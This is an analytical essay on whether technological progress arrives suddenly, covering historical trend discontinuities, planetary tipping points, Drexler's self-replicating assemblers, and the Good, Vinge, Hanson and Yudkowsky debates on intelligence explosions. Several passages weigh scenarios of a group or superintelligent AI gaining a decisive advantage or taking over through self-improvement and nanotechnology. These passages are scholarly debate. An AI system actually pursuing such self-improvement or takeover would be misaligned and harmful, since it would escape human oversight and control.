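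Missiles were even less likely to join the trend gradually. An unpowered projectile must launch at about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic, so any rocket with enough range would also be far faster than a bomber. Grace points out that someone who followed the trends in rockets and aircraft could plausibly have predicted the jump in speed.

High-temperature superconductors show that the demand for a specific cause can be too strict. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected material, a ceramic, that superconducted at about that temperature, and the next year a related material did so above 90 kelvin. Anyone who had predicted this in 1985 would have been right, despite having no mechanism to offer and a respected theory against them.

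An invention can also be important without causing a jump in the measure where one would expect it. The researchers found no discontinuity in syphilis deaths from penicillin, and nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce explosions. The first transatlantic telegraph was far faster than a ship for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

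Large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1 per cent per trend per year, so a forecaster with no specific reason to expect one might start with a probability of about 1 per cent for a given trend over the next decade. Such jumps still accounted for 14 per cent of all progress in the average trend. They also tended to come with lasting changes in the growth rate. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity.

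These rates are probably too high for an ordinary trend, because the researchers offered payments for suggested discontinuities and deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. Grace therefore treats the share of trends with a large, robust jump, 32 per cent, as an upper bound. Discontinuities were also more common in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, which had 4.6 of any size per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps, but two trends are too few to show much.

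Grace also says that much of the data is unreliable and that the method involved many judgment calls, though she would be surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries. The size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier data, as it does for the *Great Eastern*. The ship was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships, which the researchers used because they lacked a full record of the largest ships. But the warships' growth looked more like a hyperbola that would become infinite in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for the next forty years.

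### A tipping point for the whole planet

Ecologists have had a similar argument about thresholds in nature. A lake can turn from clear to murky after a small increase in pollution and stay murky even if the pollution falls. In 2012 Anthony Barnosky and colleagues proposed that human activity could push the whole biosphere past a tipping point of this kind.

Brook, Ellis and colleagues (2013), in *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?*, accepted that local tipping points exist but saw no mechanism that would make land ecosystems around the world shift together. They argued that a global tipping point is likely only if ecosystems everywhere face similar pressures and respond in similar ways, or if strong connections carry a change from one continent to another. They found that climate change, land use, the break-up of habitats and the loss of species did not meet either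 condition.

If a hundred equal forests each collapse suddenly, but at levels of warming spread evenly between 1 and 5 degrees, one forest collapses for every 0.04 degrees and their total area shrinks almost in a straight line. The total would drop suddenly only if most of the forests had the same threshold or if one collapse caused others. A chain of collapses would sustain itself only if each caused at least one more on average, which is the same condition as *k* = 1.

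Brook and colleagues did find one event that might qualify. Coral reefs seem to have vanished worldwide at the end of the Triassic period, about 200 million years ago, probably because a massive release of carbon dioxide made the oceans warmer and more acidic. A common cause affected all the reefs at once, so the loss did not have to spread from one reef to another.

Hughes, Carpenter and colleagues (2013), in *Multiscale regime shifts and planetary boundaries*, replied that the critics were confusing a tipping point with a fast change. They argued that a tipping point concerns how an ecosystem's final state depends on the pressure on it, and that the ecosystem may take thousands of years to reach that state. Land ecosystems, for example, were still adjusting to the end of the last ice age long after the ice sheets had melted. This is a fair defence of planetary thresholds, but it means giving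 up the claim that crossing one would cause a sudden change on a human timescale.

Hughes and colleagues also pointed to past global upheavals, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs, that happened even though ecosystems were only weakly connected. That example is less persuasive, because an asteroid impact and a changing climate put pressure on the whole world at once. A stronger point is that people are now connecting ecosystems through trade and travel. Almost a thousand introduced species live in the Mediterranean, for example. But Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew whether local tipping points could add up to a global one.

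More recent arguments for a planetary threshold rely mainly on the climate. *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory*, published by Ripple, Wolf and colleagues in February 2026, describes how one large shift might set off the next. Meltwater from Greenland could weaken the Atlantic currents that carry heat north, which could move tropical rains and dry out parts of the Amazon. The dying forest would then release carbon and cause more warming. The paper lists sixteen parts of the climate system that could tip, ten of which could add to global warming.

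This proposal supplies the kind of connection that Brook and colleagues could not find, but its strength is uncertain. *Interactions between tipping systems and planetary scale cascades* (Global Tipping Points, 2023) says that a cascade locking the Earth into a much hotter state is unlikely but a major concern. A follow-up, *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks* (Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues, 2025), notes that the 2023 assessment found little empirical evidence of such cascades. It adds that some systems may tip because conditions change too quickly, before those conditions reach any critical level. The Atlantic currents may be one such system, in which case no single temperature would mark their threshold.

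One possible warning sign is that a system near a tipping point responds more slowly, as Fermi's pile did. Hughes and colleagues report that climate records show this slowing before past abrupt changes. But Ripple and colleagues can place the threshold for Greenland's ice only between 0.8 and 3.4 degrees of warming, and they say scientists cannot say precisely whether the planet is close to a tipping point. Fermi's group had a measured value of *k* before they started building, but researchers have no comparable figure for how strongly one climate shift would trigger another.

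## Drexler's assembler and the store of finished designs

Drexler's nanotechnology scenario includes a specific cause for a sudden change. The first assembler would copy itself and then build products engineers had already designed. The chemist Richard Smalley disputed that an assembler could work at all, which is a separate question from whether it would transform the world abruptly.

### The scenario in *Engines of Creation*

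Drexler (1986), in *Engines of Creation*, expected design to advance faster than construction. Physicists already know the laws that govern molecules, so engineers can design molecular machines and simulate them on computers before anyone can build them. In his scenario, a laboratory completes the first general assembler, which copies itself, as do its copies, and soon there are enough assemblers to produce goods in bulk. Their owners then build the waiting designs almost at once.

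Drexler called the preparatory work design-ahead. He expected competition to drive it, because companies and countries that saw a general fabrication tool coming would plan how to use it before it arrived. Years of quiet design work might then "erupt into hardware with unprecedented suddenness". He was sure design-ahead would occur, but not when it would start or how far it would go. In *Design-ahead*, a mailing-list message, Sterlynne (2000) quoted the passage and urged readers to begin at once.

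A store of finished designs could produce a jump even if design never sped up. Suppose people have designed products for assemblers to build, and these are ten years ahead of anything ordinary factories can make. If the owners of the first assemblers build them within a month, the best products advance by ten years in that month. A jump of a hundred years, the size that AI Impacts called large, would require designs much further ahead of ordinary products.

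### How fast the machines could multiply

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's estimate of how quickly an assembler could copy itself. Its parts, including a simple computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms. Drexler allowed a billion to leave a wide margin and assumed the machine could place a million atoms per second. One copy would then take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a bacterium needs to replicate under good conditions.

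If a machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself and every copy does the same, the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2³⁶, about 69 billion, in ten hours. If only the first machine made copies, it would produce 36 in that time. If the machines consist mostly of carbon, all 69 billion would weigh little more than a milligram. With enough raw material and energy, the total would reach a kilogram after another five and a half hours.

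Drexler later favoured nanofactories, machines the size of a desktop or larger, over free-floating assemblers. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), he describes conveyors that carry molecular parts, spaced a nanometre apart, at 10 centimetres per second, which would allow 100 million reactions per second in each device. He reduces this figure a hundredfold to allow for practical difficulties and still concludes that a metre-sized nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) gives a looser limit of 10,000 seconds for doubling a stock of production machinery.

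Going from one machine to a billion takes 30 doublings. The table shows how long this would take at various copying times.

| Time to make one copy | Time to go from one machine to a billion |
|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 8.3 hours |
| 10,000 seconds | 3.5 days |
| 1 week | 7 months |
| 1 month | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 15 years |

Growth is exponential in every row, but most people would call only the first few sudden. Drexler's 1,000 seconds also assumes adequate energy and cooling. He expected the energy needed to be on the same scale as for producing metals from ore. Suppose a nanofactory weighs a tonne and takes 50 megajoules per kilogram to build, about as much as aluminium smelting uses. Building one in 1,000 seconds would then require 50 megawatts. If one nanofactory and all its copies kept copying themselves at this rate, it would take little more than five hours for them to need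 more power than the world now uses. From then on, they could multiply only as fast as their owners could expand the energy supply.

### A sharp line between no assembler and a general one

Even if assemblers can copy themselves quickly, a store of finished designs can be built all at once only if the step from no assembler to a general one is abrupt, the designs work without testing on the real assembler, and everything else in manufacturing is automated.

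Lyle Burkhead (1999) complained on a mailing list that nobody had defended the "Assembler Breakthrough" as Drexler's book described it, and predicted that nanotechnology would emerge gradually. Hanson later described what gradual progress might look like. Production lines would join small molecules into larger and larger pieces, and over the years the lines would become cheaper, faster and more reliable. They would also handle more kinds of molecule, bond them at more angles and need less human help. The products would improve only as quickly as the production lines did.

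Drexler himself also describes the route as gradual. In 2015 he told Open Philanthropy that a "continuous gradient" of advances connects soft nanotechnology, in which molecules such as proteins and DNA assemble themselves in solution, with hard, dry nanofactories. An early machine might be a kind of molecular 3D printer that works in water and moves in steps of about a nanometre. Such printers would help build more capable machines, though Drexler thought the early ones would probably matter less than other work in synthetic biology. He also expected an efficient nanofactory to need specialised mechanisms for different materials and to become general-purpose by combining many of them. A design for the finished nanofactory would be useless to someone who had only the first few mechanisms.

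Gradual improvement in a tool can suddenly change what people can do with it, as when the range of aircraft reached the width of the Atlantic. Gains in a machine's accuracy might have the same effect. If a machine takes a billion steps to build and each step fails with probability *p*, the chance of a flawless copy is about *e*^(−10⁹*p*). With one error in every 100 million steps, only one copy in 22,000 is flawless. With one in a billion, 37 per cent are flawless, and with one in ten billion, a hundredfold improvement on the first rate, 90 per cent are.

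However, a device that takes only a million steps becomes reliable at an error rate a thousand times higher. Simpler products would become reliable earlier, and the range of things people could build would grow steadily. Engineers could also make the change more gradual by testing parts before joining them and by designing machines that tolerate some flaws.

A machine's ability to copy itself is a more promising candidate for a threshold because it affects the supply of machines. But in 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out that this ability also comes in degrees. A machine might make 25, 50, 90 or 99 per cent of itself and still need an expensive computer chip from elsewhere. Suppose a nanofactory makes a fraction *f* of the value of each new nanofactory at negligible cost, and its owners buy the rest. A fixed budget pays for 1/(1 − *f*) times as many nanofactories as it would if *f* were zero. That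 is ten times as many at 90 per cent and a hundred times at 99 per cent.

The same formula gives the number of neutrons in a nuclear pile that is below the critical point and has an outside supply of neutrons. Complete self-replication is therefore a real threshold, because nanofactories that reach it no longer need any bought parts. But nanofactories would already have become dramatically cheaper before anyone reached it.

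People who follow the field would probably see this coming. Open Philanthropy consulted five people, including Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, for its review of atomically precise manufacturing, Drexler's preferred name for the technology. They thought a sudden increase in dangerous capabilities was extremely unlikely to surprise a close observer unless someone developed the technology in a secret "Manhattan Project". They disagreed about how plausible such a project was. This does not rule out a discontinuity, since experts can foresee a sudden change, as Fermi's group did.

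### Designs that work first time

In 1996 Dan Clemmensen, a contributor to a mailing list, asked Hanson what would slow nanotechnology down if each improvement helped produce the next. Hanson (1996), in *The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, replied that such feedback implies only "change at some speed". People would still have to imagine, design, test, tune and market each product, and molecular machines would be very complex. Clemmensen thought people might exchange designs informally, as cooks trade recipes. Hanson agreed that good free designs might eventually become widespread, but thought much else might have changed by then and private designs might still be far better.

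Design-ahead partly answers Hanson's objection, because engineers could imagine and design products before the assembler arrived. They could do much less of the testing and tuning in advance. Suppose a product has 5,000 different parts, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of working as the simulation predicts. The chance that they all work first time is less than 1 per cent, and on average five of them need correcting. A nanofactory could build a new prototype within hours, so the corrections might take far less time than they do today. But a product that needed a hundred rounds of testing would take a little over three months at a round a day, and about two years at a round a week.

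Yudkowsky thought Drexler's assumptions in *Nanosystems* were properly conservative except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that a failed component fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Software shows how unsafe that assumption can be. Programmers control every bit in a computer, but they still have to do an enormous amount of work to make the bits do what people want.

It is also unclear how far ahead people can design. In a 1999 mailing-list discussion, one contributor said designers can always design things that their era can't yet build, as Leonardo da Vinci did when he drew tanks. Billy Brown replied by asking whether Leonardo could have designed a space shuttle. Brown believed designs prepared in advance would give the first group with an assembler a huge and immediate advantage. But he thought advanced nanotechnology would be far more complex than anything people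 had built, so designers would need automated engineering to get beyond the simplest designs.

Freitas and Merkle also recommend design-ahead as a way to find a route to the assembler. Engineers would first design the machine they wanted, then a simpler machine that could build it, and so on until they reached something they could already make. Merkle compares the intermediate machines to base camps on a tall mountain. The method is a sensible way to shorten development, but each intermediate machine would be useful in itself, so some of the benefits would arrive before the final assembler. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle thought an assembler might take one to two decades to develop, but more than two decades later nobody has built one.

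The store of designs has also not grown as Drexler expected. In 2015, almost thirty years after his book, he was still listing basic preparations, such as a design language and an early "parts catalogue". Companies have little reason to pay for designs they may not be able to use for decades. If the assembler seemed only a few years away, many more companies would have reason to prepare, but no single group would be likely to own all the best designs.

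Biologists could get cells to produce proteins from chosen amino-acid sequences, but for decades they had great difficulty working out which sequence would fold into a desired shape. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that soft nanotechnology in general is relatively easy to make and difficult to design, while hard nanotechnology is the reverse. His store of finished designs is therefore plausible only for the later, hard stage. If development begins with proteins and DNA, as he recommends, engineers will be able to build the early tools before they have good designs for them.

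### The rest of manufacturing

A factory needs more than the ability to place atoms. Hanson (1999) argued in *Dreams of Autarky* that futurists often imagine part of the economy becoming largely independent of the rest, although specialisation and trade made people rich. He estimated that manufacturing accounted for about 15 per cent of GDP, and its physical capital for about 5 per cent. Control over atoms directly promises to make only that physical capital very cheap.

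If that capital became free and nothing else changed, the savings would let the economy produce about 5 per cent more, or about a year and a half of growth at the rate Hanson reported for 1995. If all of manufacturing became free, the economy could produce about 18 per cent more, or roughly five years of growth. Faster copying cannot raise these savings, because a cost cannot fall below zero.

The calculation leaves out new products, which are the main reason to expect a large effect. Today's spending on manufacturing does not measure how much people would value far better computers or medical devices that could repair cells. Advocates can therefore reject 18 per cent as a ceiling on the total benefit, but they then have to explain how quickly the new products would appear and whether other parts of the economy would hold them back.

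Hanson uses the term "genie" nanotechnology for small factories that could make almost any consumer product, including more factories, from a design file and a few simple chemicals. Such a factory would have to work out how to make any design it received, then handle quality control, waste and errors without human help. *Social Implications of Nanotech* (Hanson 2003) separates the economic assumption that manufacturing becomes cheap and atomically precise from the further assumption that it becomes general-purpose. The first could bring smaller computers and medical devices that float in the bloodstream. Under the second, general-purpose plants would replace most specialised ones, as general-purpose computers replaced most specialised signal-processing equipment.

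In 1999 Hanson objected that complete automation would need much more advanced artificial intelligence than anyone had. This objection is weaker now. He also suggested that software might collectively become much smarter than people long before any single program could pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation. Language models have since passed versions of that test, though they are not collectively much smarter than people in every respect. But they run on chips from a worldwide supply chain, which fits his broader point about interdependence.

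### The 2013 exchange

Drexler and Hanson argued about whether nanotechnology would arrive suddenly after Drexler published *Radical Abundance* in 2013. Peter (2013), in a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, called the book more cautious than Drexler's earlier ones. Hanson (2013), in *My Critique Of Drexler*, accepted that physical law allows full nanotechnology and said that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong. He granted that Drexler had argued with great care that the technology was possible, but complained that Drexler had offered "no argument for why we should expect sudden nanotech" beyond the fact that a mature form could do many things quickly.

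Drexler called his method exploratory engineering: working out what known physical laws allow people to build. Hanson replied that this is little guide to how fast anyone will develop the technology. Drexler's conclusions were consistent with progress continuing at present rates for several centuries, or much more slowly over millennia. The fact that modern jets can circle the world quickly hardly meant that the first industrial nation could take over the world. Yet Drexler's warnings about military imbalances and terrorism depended on nanotechnology arriving suddenly.

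Hanson guessed that in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way to full nanotechnology, with no noticeable acceleration. He concluded that one to three centuries remained, but at a constant pace his percentages imply about 60 to 240 years. He did not say how to measure the distance, so his guess is open to the same objection that critics make to vague claims of progress. He did ask experts for better estimates.

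Drexler replied that Hanson was extrapolating from the wrong field. Most research funded as "nanotechnology" was materials science, and he wrote that US programmes had deliberately turned away from atomically precise manufacturing. He said that predicting his proposal from their progress was like predicting passenger aircraft from catapults. He argued that the relevant progress was in the molecular sciences, where the largest atomically precise structures had grown from hundreds of atoms to many millions since 1986. He added that he had described a potential for rapid change without predicting it, and that the book and one of its appendices gave a technical basis for that potential.

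The growth from hundreds of atoms to millions, a doubling roughly every two years, is an important correction to Hanson's picture of slow progress. But a structure's size is only one of the things that matter, and steady doubling is not evidence of a coming jump. The misdirected funding could explain why progress had been slow, and better funding might speed it up, but neither would make the change abrupt.

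Hanson accepted that Drexler had not insisted nanotechnology would come soon, but said Drexler's analysis of its social effects consistently relied on it arriving suddenly. As Hanson read Drexler's book, its main argument for suddenness was that people could send new designs around the world as digital files. Writers, musicians and programmers already distribute their work this way, but novels and music do not improve rapidly, and Hanson thought the gains in software probably came from better hardware.

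Drexler answered by quoting the book on how quickly products could change. He argued that even replacing some components with lighter, stronger and cheaper ones could lead customers to abandon existing products and cause their supply chains to collapse. With atomically precise manufacturing, most of the delays from prototyping, production engineering and building plants would disappear, and production could expand quickly. Hanson agreed that industry could rapidly use a mature technology if one suddenly appeared, but he was asking how quickly the technology itself would mature. He added that novels, music and software already had few such delays and were not improving much faster than before.

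Hanson was right that Drexler had not answered this question in the exchange. Drexler's arguments make it plausible that products would change quickly once capable nanofactories existed, but they do not establish that capable nanofactories would arrive quickly. The distinction between potential and prediction answers the charge that Drexler forecast a date, but it does not help a government decide how much to prepare for a sudden arrival, because that depends on how likely one is.

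Hanson's comparison is less convincing. It is hard to say whether novels are improving, and readers, unlike airlines buying engines, do not buy them for measurable performance. Software is a better test, but Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that in several areas better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. The comparison does support the narrower point that even when copying and distribution are fast, people still have to do the slow work of finding better designs. Drexler could reply that physical products take much longer to produce, so removing those delays could speed up their improvement more than it did for software.

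### Yudkowsky's argument from self-sufficiency

In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had given a more specific reason to expect a sudden advantage. A company that improves its software still has to buy chips and electricity from others. It cannot easily improve those inputs, and when its suppliers improve them, their other customers benefit too. A nanofactory that could make its own components and solar cells from common materials would not need those suppliers. Its owners could use each improvement to make the next and keep the gains to themselves.

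In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson argued that to outgrow everyone else, a small group would need a powerful technology whose progress depended only on advances within that technology. He knew of none. Yudkowsky answered part of this argument by offering advanced nanotechnology as a possible example. Interdependence makes the rest of the world valuable to a group, but a group whose own advances sped up its further progress enough might do better alone.

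Yudkowsky considered whether one of a hundred groups trying to build self-replicating machines could take over the world if it succeeded a week before the others. Robert Freitas had calculated that some kinds of replicator could spread across the Earth in two days, but Yudkowsky objected that the group would also need weapons or some other means of control, which would require a great deal of design work. He added that, since machines can be partly self-replicating, its rivals would probably have factories nearly as good, as well as nuclear missiles. He was willing to believe that nanotechnology would develop gradually, mainly because design and engineering would remain difficult after manufacturing had become easy.

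Yudkowsky still expected such a world to be less stable. Today, a laboratory that makes a battery 50 per cent better usually faces years of work before anyone can manufacture it cheaply. If armies could rebuild their equipment within minutes, news of the same battery could cause an immediate military crisis. Small leads would matter more, even if all countries had started out equal.

Yudkowsky added another technology, computer emulations of human researchers, to get a large advantage from a very short lead. If the emulations ran at 10,000 times human speed, a 50-minute lead would give them almost a year to work on further improvements, including the slow design work that otherwise limits nanotechnology. Yudkowsky used the scenario to illustrate how unstable a race could become, and did not expect it to happen this way. The sudden advantage comes from combining fast manufacturing with fast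 research, whereas in the original assembler scenario people had already finished the research.

### Protein design and Epoch AI's proposal

AI has already removed one obstacle on Drexler's preferred route. Drexler makes this case in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, an undated essay that cites work from 2024. He says that AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, and newer systems that design proteins have reopened the path he proposed in 1981, after forty years of disappointing progress. But he says the chain of necessary developments "remains long" and runs through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to become the bottleneck again and AI to set the pace. This is closer to Hanson's 1996 position than to a scenario in which the designs are finished before the assembler arrives.

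The statistician Cosma Shalizi is more doubtful that molecular technology is heading towards Drexler's machines. In a July 2026 update to *Nanotechnology*, a web page he began in 1995, Shalizi writes that the technology keeps improving but has not developed along Drexler's lines. Even researchers whom Drexler inspired have moved away from rigid molecular machines and towards wet, random and chemical processes. Shalizi expects powerful molecular technologies that resemble biology more than clockwork. These could still have large effects, but designs for rigid machines would be of little use in developing them.

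Some forecasters now expect AI to develop nanotechnology very quickly. Ajeya Cotra has predicted that a vast population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, Denain and Ho (2026) object that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely estimated how difficult particular technologies are to develop.

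One proposed procedure for estimating how long AI systems would take to develop a technology, or what resources they would need, starts with a precise definition of the technology. The researcher then makes explicit assumptions about the AI systems, such as how many there are, how fast they work and what physical equipment they control, and bases the estimate on those assumptions. Varying them would show which ones matter most. If a billion AI systems as good as top human experts could build nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too.

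Such an estimate is likely to depend heavily on how long the laboratory work takes. Suppose a nanofactory would take human researchers 30 years to develop, including 25 years of design and analysis and five years of experiments that nobody can speed up or run in parallel. AI systems that worked a hundred times faster would finish the design and analysis in three months, but the project would still take more than five years. If such experiments made up only six months of the 30 years, the project would take about nine and a half months. Cotra's forecast could be right or wrong depending on how long these experiments take, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

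Denain and Ho know of only one public example of the kind of analysis they want. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. At three weeks per doubling, a thousandfold expansion would take about seven months, far faster than any economy has ever grown. The result concerns solar power and robots, not nanofactories, but it suggests that the energy supply might grow much more slowly than Drexler's replicators, which could copy themselves in 17 minutes.

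Exploratory engineering has had some successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they existed. Denain and Ho acknowledge that they chose these examples to support their case, and that the full record might look worse. They also say that it is easier to show a plausible way to build something than to predict when it will exist.

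## Vinge's argument for a singularity made by machines

In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nanotechnology would not bring about a singularity by itself, because people would still face huge problems designing complex machines to build with it. Vinge agreed. In his argument, machines more intelligent than people take over the design work.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Vinge built on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design an even better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow.

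In his 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

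Good's definition makes the machine a better designer than any person, but the machine might still be unable to design something much better than itself. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale and its successors score 101, 101.5, 101.75 and so on, with each gain half the last. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 102. Good also didn't say how long each step would take, so his explosion could take days or centuries.

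Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. His prediction about the design was more accurate. He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the most capable AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks.

### Vinge's four claims

Vinge first wrote about the singularity in *Omni* magazine in 1983 and gave the full argument at a NASA symposium ten years later. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, makes four main claims:

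1. People will soon create intelligence greater than their own, through AI, computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biology.
2. The new minds will speed up progress, including progress in creating still more intelligent minds.
3. Each step will take less time than the one before, because the new minds can run simulations much faster.
4. The whole transition may therefore take months or less.

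Vinge based the first claim largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected it to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, and the "Post-Human era" to begin "a month or two (or a day or two)" later.

In Vinge's argument, the change is sudden because each step takes less time than the one before. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent more capable. Capability then doubles in a little over seven years if each design takes a year, and in a little over a week if each takes a day. Smarter machines build smarter machines in both cases, but only the faster change would look like a break in history.

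Vinge expected shorter steps by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a new trait by letting animals live or die with it. People can imagine the result of an action before trying it, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that computers that run such simulations faster still would create a change as great as the one that separated people from other animals.

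However, computers had been running some simulations much faster than people could for decades before 1993. Vinge could answer that people still had to choose what to simulate and decide what to do with the results, and that a machine able to do both would remove the delay this causes. But he did not estimate how much of the time needed for research is due to that delay. Researchers can also simulate only what they already understand well enough to model, and they have to do experiments for the rest.

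The analogy is also hard to reconcile with another part of the essay, because Vinge's argument for suddenness depends mainly on speed. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind, and believed that the strong form was the better guide to the future. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thought.

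### Hanson's objections

In 1998 Hanson collected comments on the essay from a dozen or so writers and published them with Vinge's replies. In his own comment, Hanson accepted that a much wider variety of minds would probably begin to appear within a century, including human minds copied into computers, and that easy improvements to those minds could cause spurts of economic growth. But he objected to the claim that smarter minds would produce even smarter ones at an ever faster rate.

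One objection is that faster calculation would make some kinds of production cheaper and so raise world output once, without raising its growth rate. Suppose output rises by 20 per cent while the growth rate stays at 3.4 per cent a year. The world would then stay about five and a half years ahead of its old path. Vinge's singularity would require a long series of such gains, each making the next come sooner.

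Hanson also argued that design tasks get harder as designers improve. He imagined an engineer who repeatedly works on becoming 1 per cent smarter. Suppose the first improvement takes a month. If the task never gets harder, each later improvement takes about 1 per cent less time than the one before, and the engineer completes infinitely many of them in 101 months. If each task is 1 per cent harder than the last, every improvement takes a month and intelligence grows exponentially, with no explosion. If each is 2 per cent harder, progress slows down.

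His evidence was that people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers get better at their jobs more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Engineers had much better computers for designing chips, but Moore's law had not sped up.

These examples show that improvements often get harder, but not that they would get harder fast enough to cancel the gains from a machine that could redesign itself. Students and factory workers cannot redesign their own brains. Moore's law is the best example, because chips help engineers design better chips. The steady doubling suggests that the problems became harder about as fast as the engineers and their tools improved. Machines would have to improve chip design faster than that to shorten the doubling time.

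In the mailing-list discussion that followed, Hanson examined a scenario of Yudkowsky's, which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. In it, computers reach human ability in about 2035 and take over the work of improving computers. They take two years to double their speed. The same amount of work then takes one year, then six months, and so on, so computing power becomes infinite after four years.

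Hanson replied that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time of computer hardware. He also doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers would halve that time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation only to illustrate positive feedback, and that it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. His prediction therefore depends less on Moore's law, but Hanson has no calculation to check.

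### Finney's threshold

Hanson found two problems with the idea that faster processors bring faster progress. Progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Over the past century, computers had become vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list, suggested that computing might have to pass a threshold before it mattered. Crude simulations contribute little to research, and in 1998 computers had only a tiny share of the world's thinking power. If that share kept growing, and if computers came to have problem-solving methods as good as people's, they would eventually do most of the world's thinking.

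This explains why fast computers had made so little difference, but it does not produce a sudden change. Suppose all human brains together have 100 units of thinking power and all computers have 1, and the computers' power doubles every two years. The total grows by only 1 per cent in the first two years. Between years 12 and 14 it grows by 39 per cent, and eventually it almost doubles every two years. Growth accelerates greatly but without a jump in the total, and the computers' share takes about 13 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent.

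Hanson said he was not sure that a doubling every two years was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. World output growing at that rate, about 41 per cent a year, would easily meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth, but it would rise by only 3 to 6 per cent in the "month or two" that Vinge mentioned. A threshold in the quality of simulations could be sharper than one in the quantity of computing, but Finney did not say where that threshold might be.

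### More's "Surge" and Yudkowsky's "Transcend Point"

The philosopher Max More had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he questioned two later steps. The first was from human-level AI to superintelligence. He pointed out that human researchers already have human-level intelligence and have not made themselves much smarter. Machines that thought faster than people, but no better, would still have to wait for experiments. He thought large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

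The second step went from superintelligence to a transformed world. A superintelligent machine would need money and cooperation from people and companies, and most of them would work at their usual pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before they saw clear gains in productivity. For these reasons, More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with progress faster than ever but no sudden break.

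Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called More's doubt about the first step the best objection in the debate. He answered that people cannot rewrite their own brains, whereas an AI could rewrite its own program once it understood how the program was organised. He called the point at which it reached this understanding the Transcend Point. After that, each gain in intelligence would make the program more efficient, and the extra efficiency would produce another gain at least as large, which is similar to the condition for a nuclear chain reaction.

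Yudkowsky's answer comes closer than Vinge's essay to meeting the critics' demand, because it names a specific ability and explains why it would start a runaway process. But he had no measurement of how large each gain would be, and he called his conclusions "educated guesses". He repeatedly acknowledged that More could be right. He wrote that the human level of intelligence might be a bottleneck for every kind of mind, since all people are at roughly that level, although he thought this unlikely. His best guess was that an AI would get stuck below the human level and then improve rapidly past it. If one got stuck at the human level, he expected it to break through within ten years.

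His answer addresses More's second doubt much less well. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligent machine to create nanotechnology and use it to build whatever it needed. Vinge also thought it plausible that such machines would soon have their own infrastructure and not depend on people. If so, the speed of the transformation depends partly on how long nanotechnology would take to develop, and that question was also the main gap in Drexler's scenario.

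### Vinge's replies

Bostrom had divided Vinge's idea into three claims, which he called Verticality (progress becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (machines become far more intelligent than people) and Unpredictability (nobody can foresee what comes afterwards). He asked whether it would still be a singularity if the first two were true and the third false. He thought some things would be predictable, such as that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

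Vinge replied that he used "singularity" as a metaphor for a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it, and that he did not claim anything would become infinite. He reduced his idea to two points. The first was that people would plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technology kept progressing for another few years, and the second was that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than past advances. He considered a vertical curve of progress only a plausible side effect.

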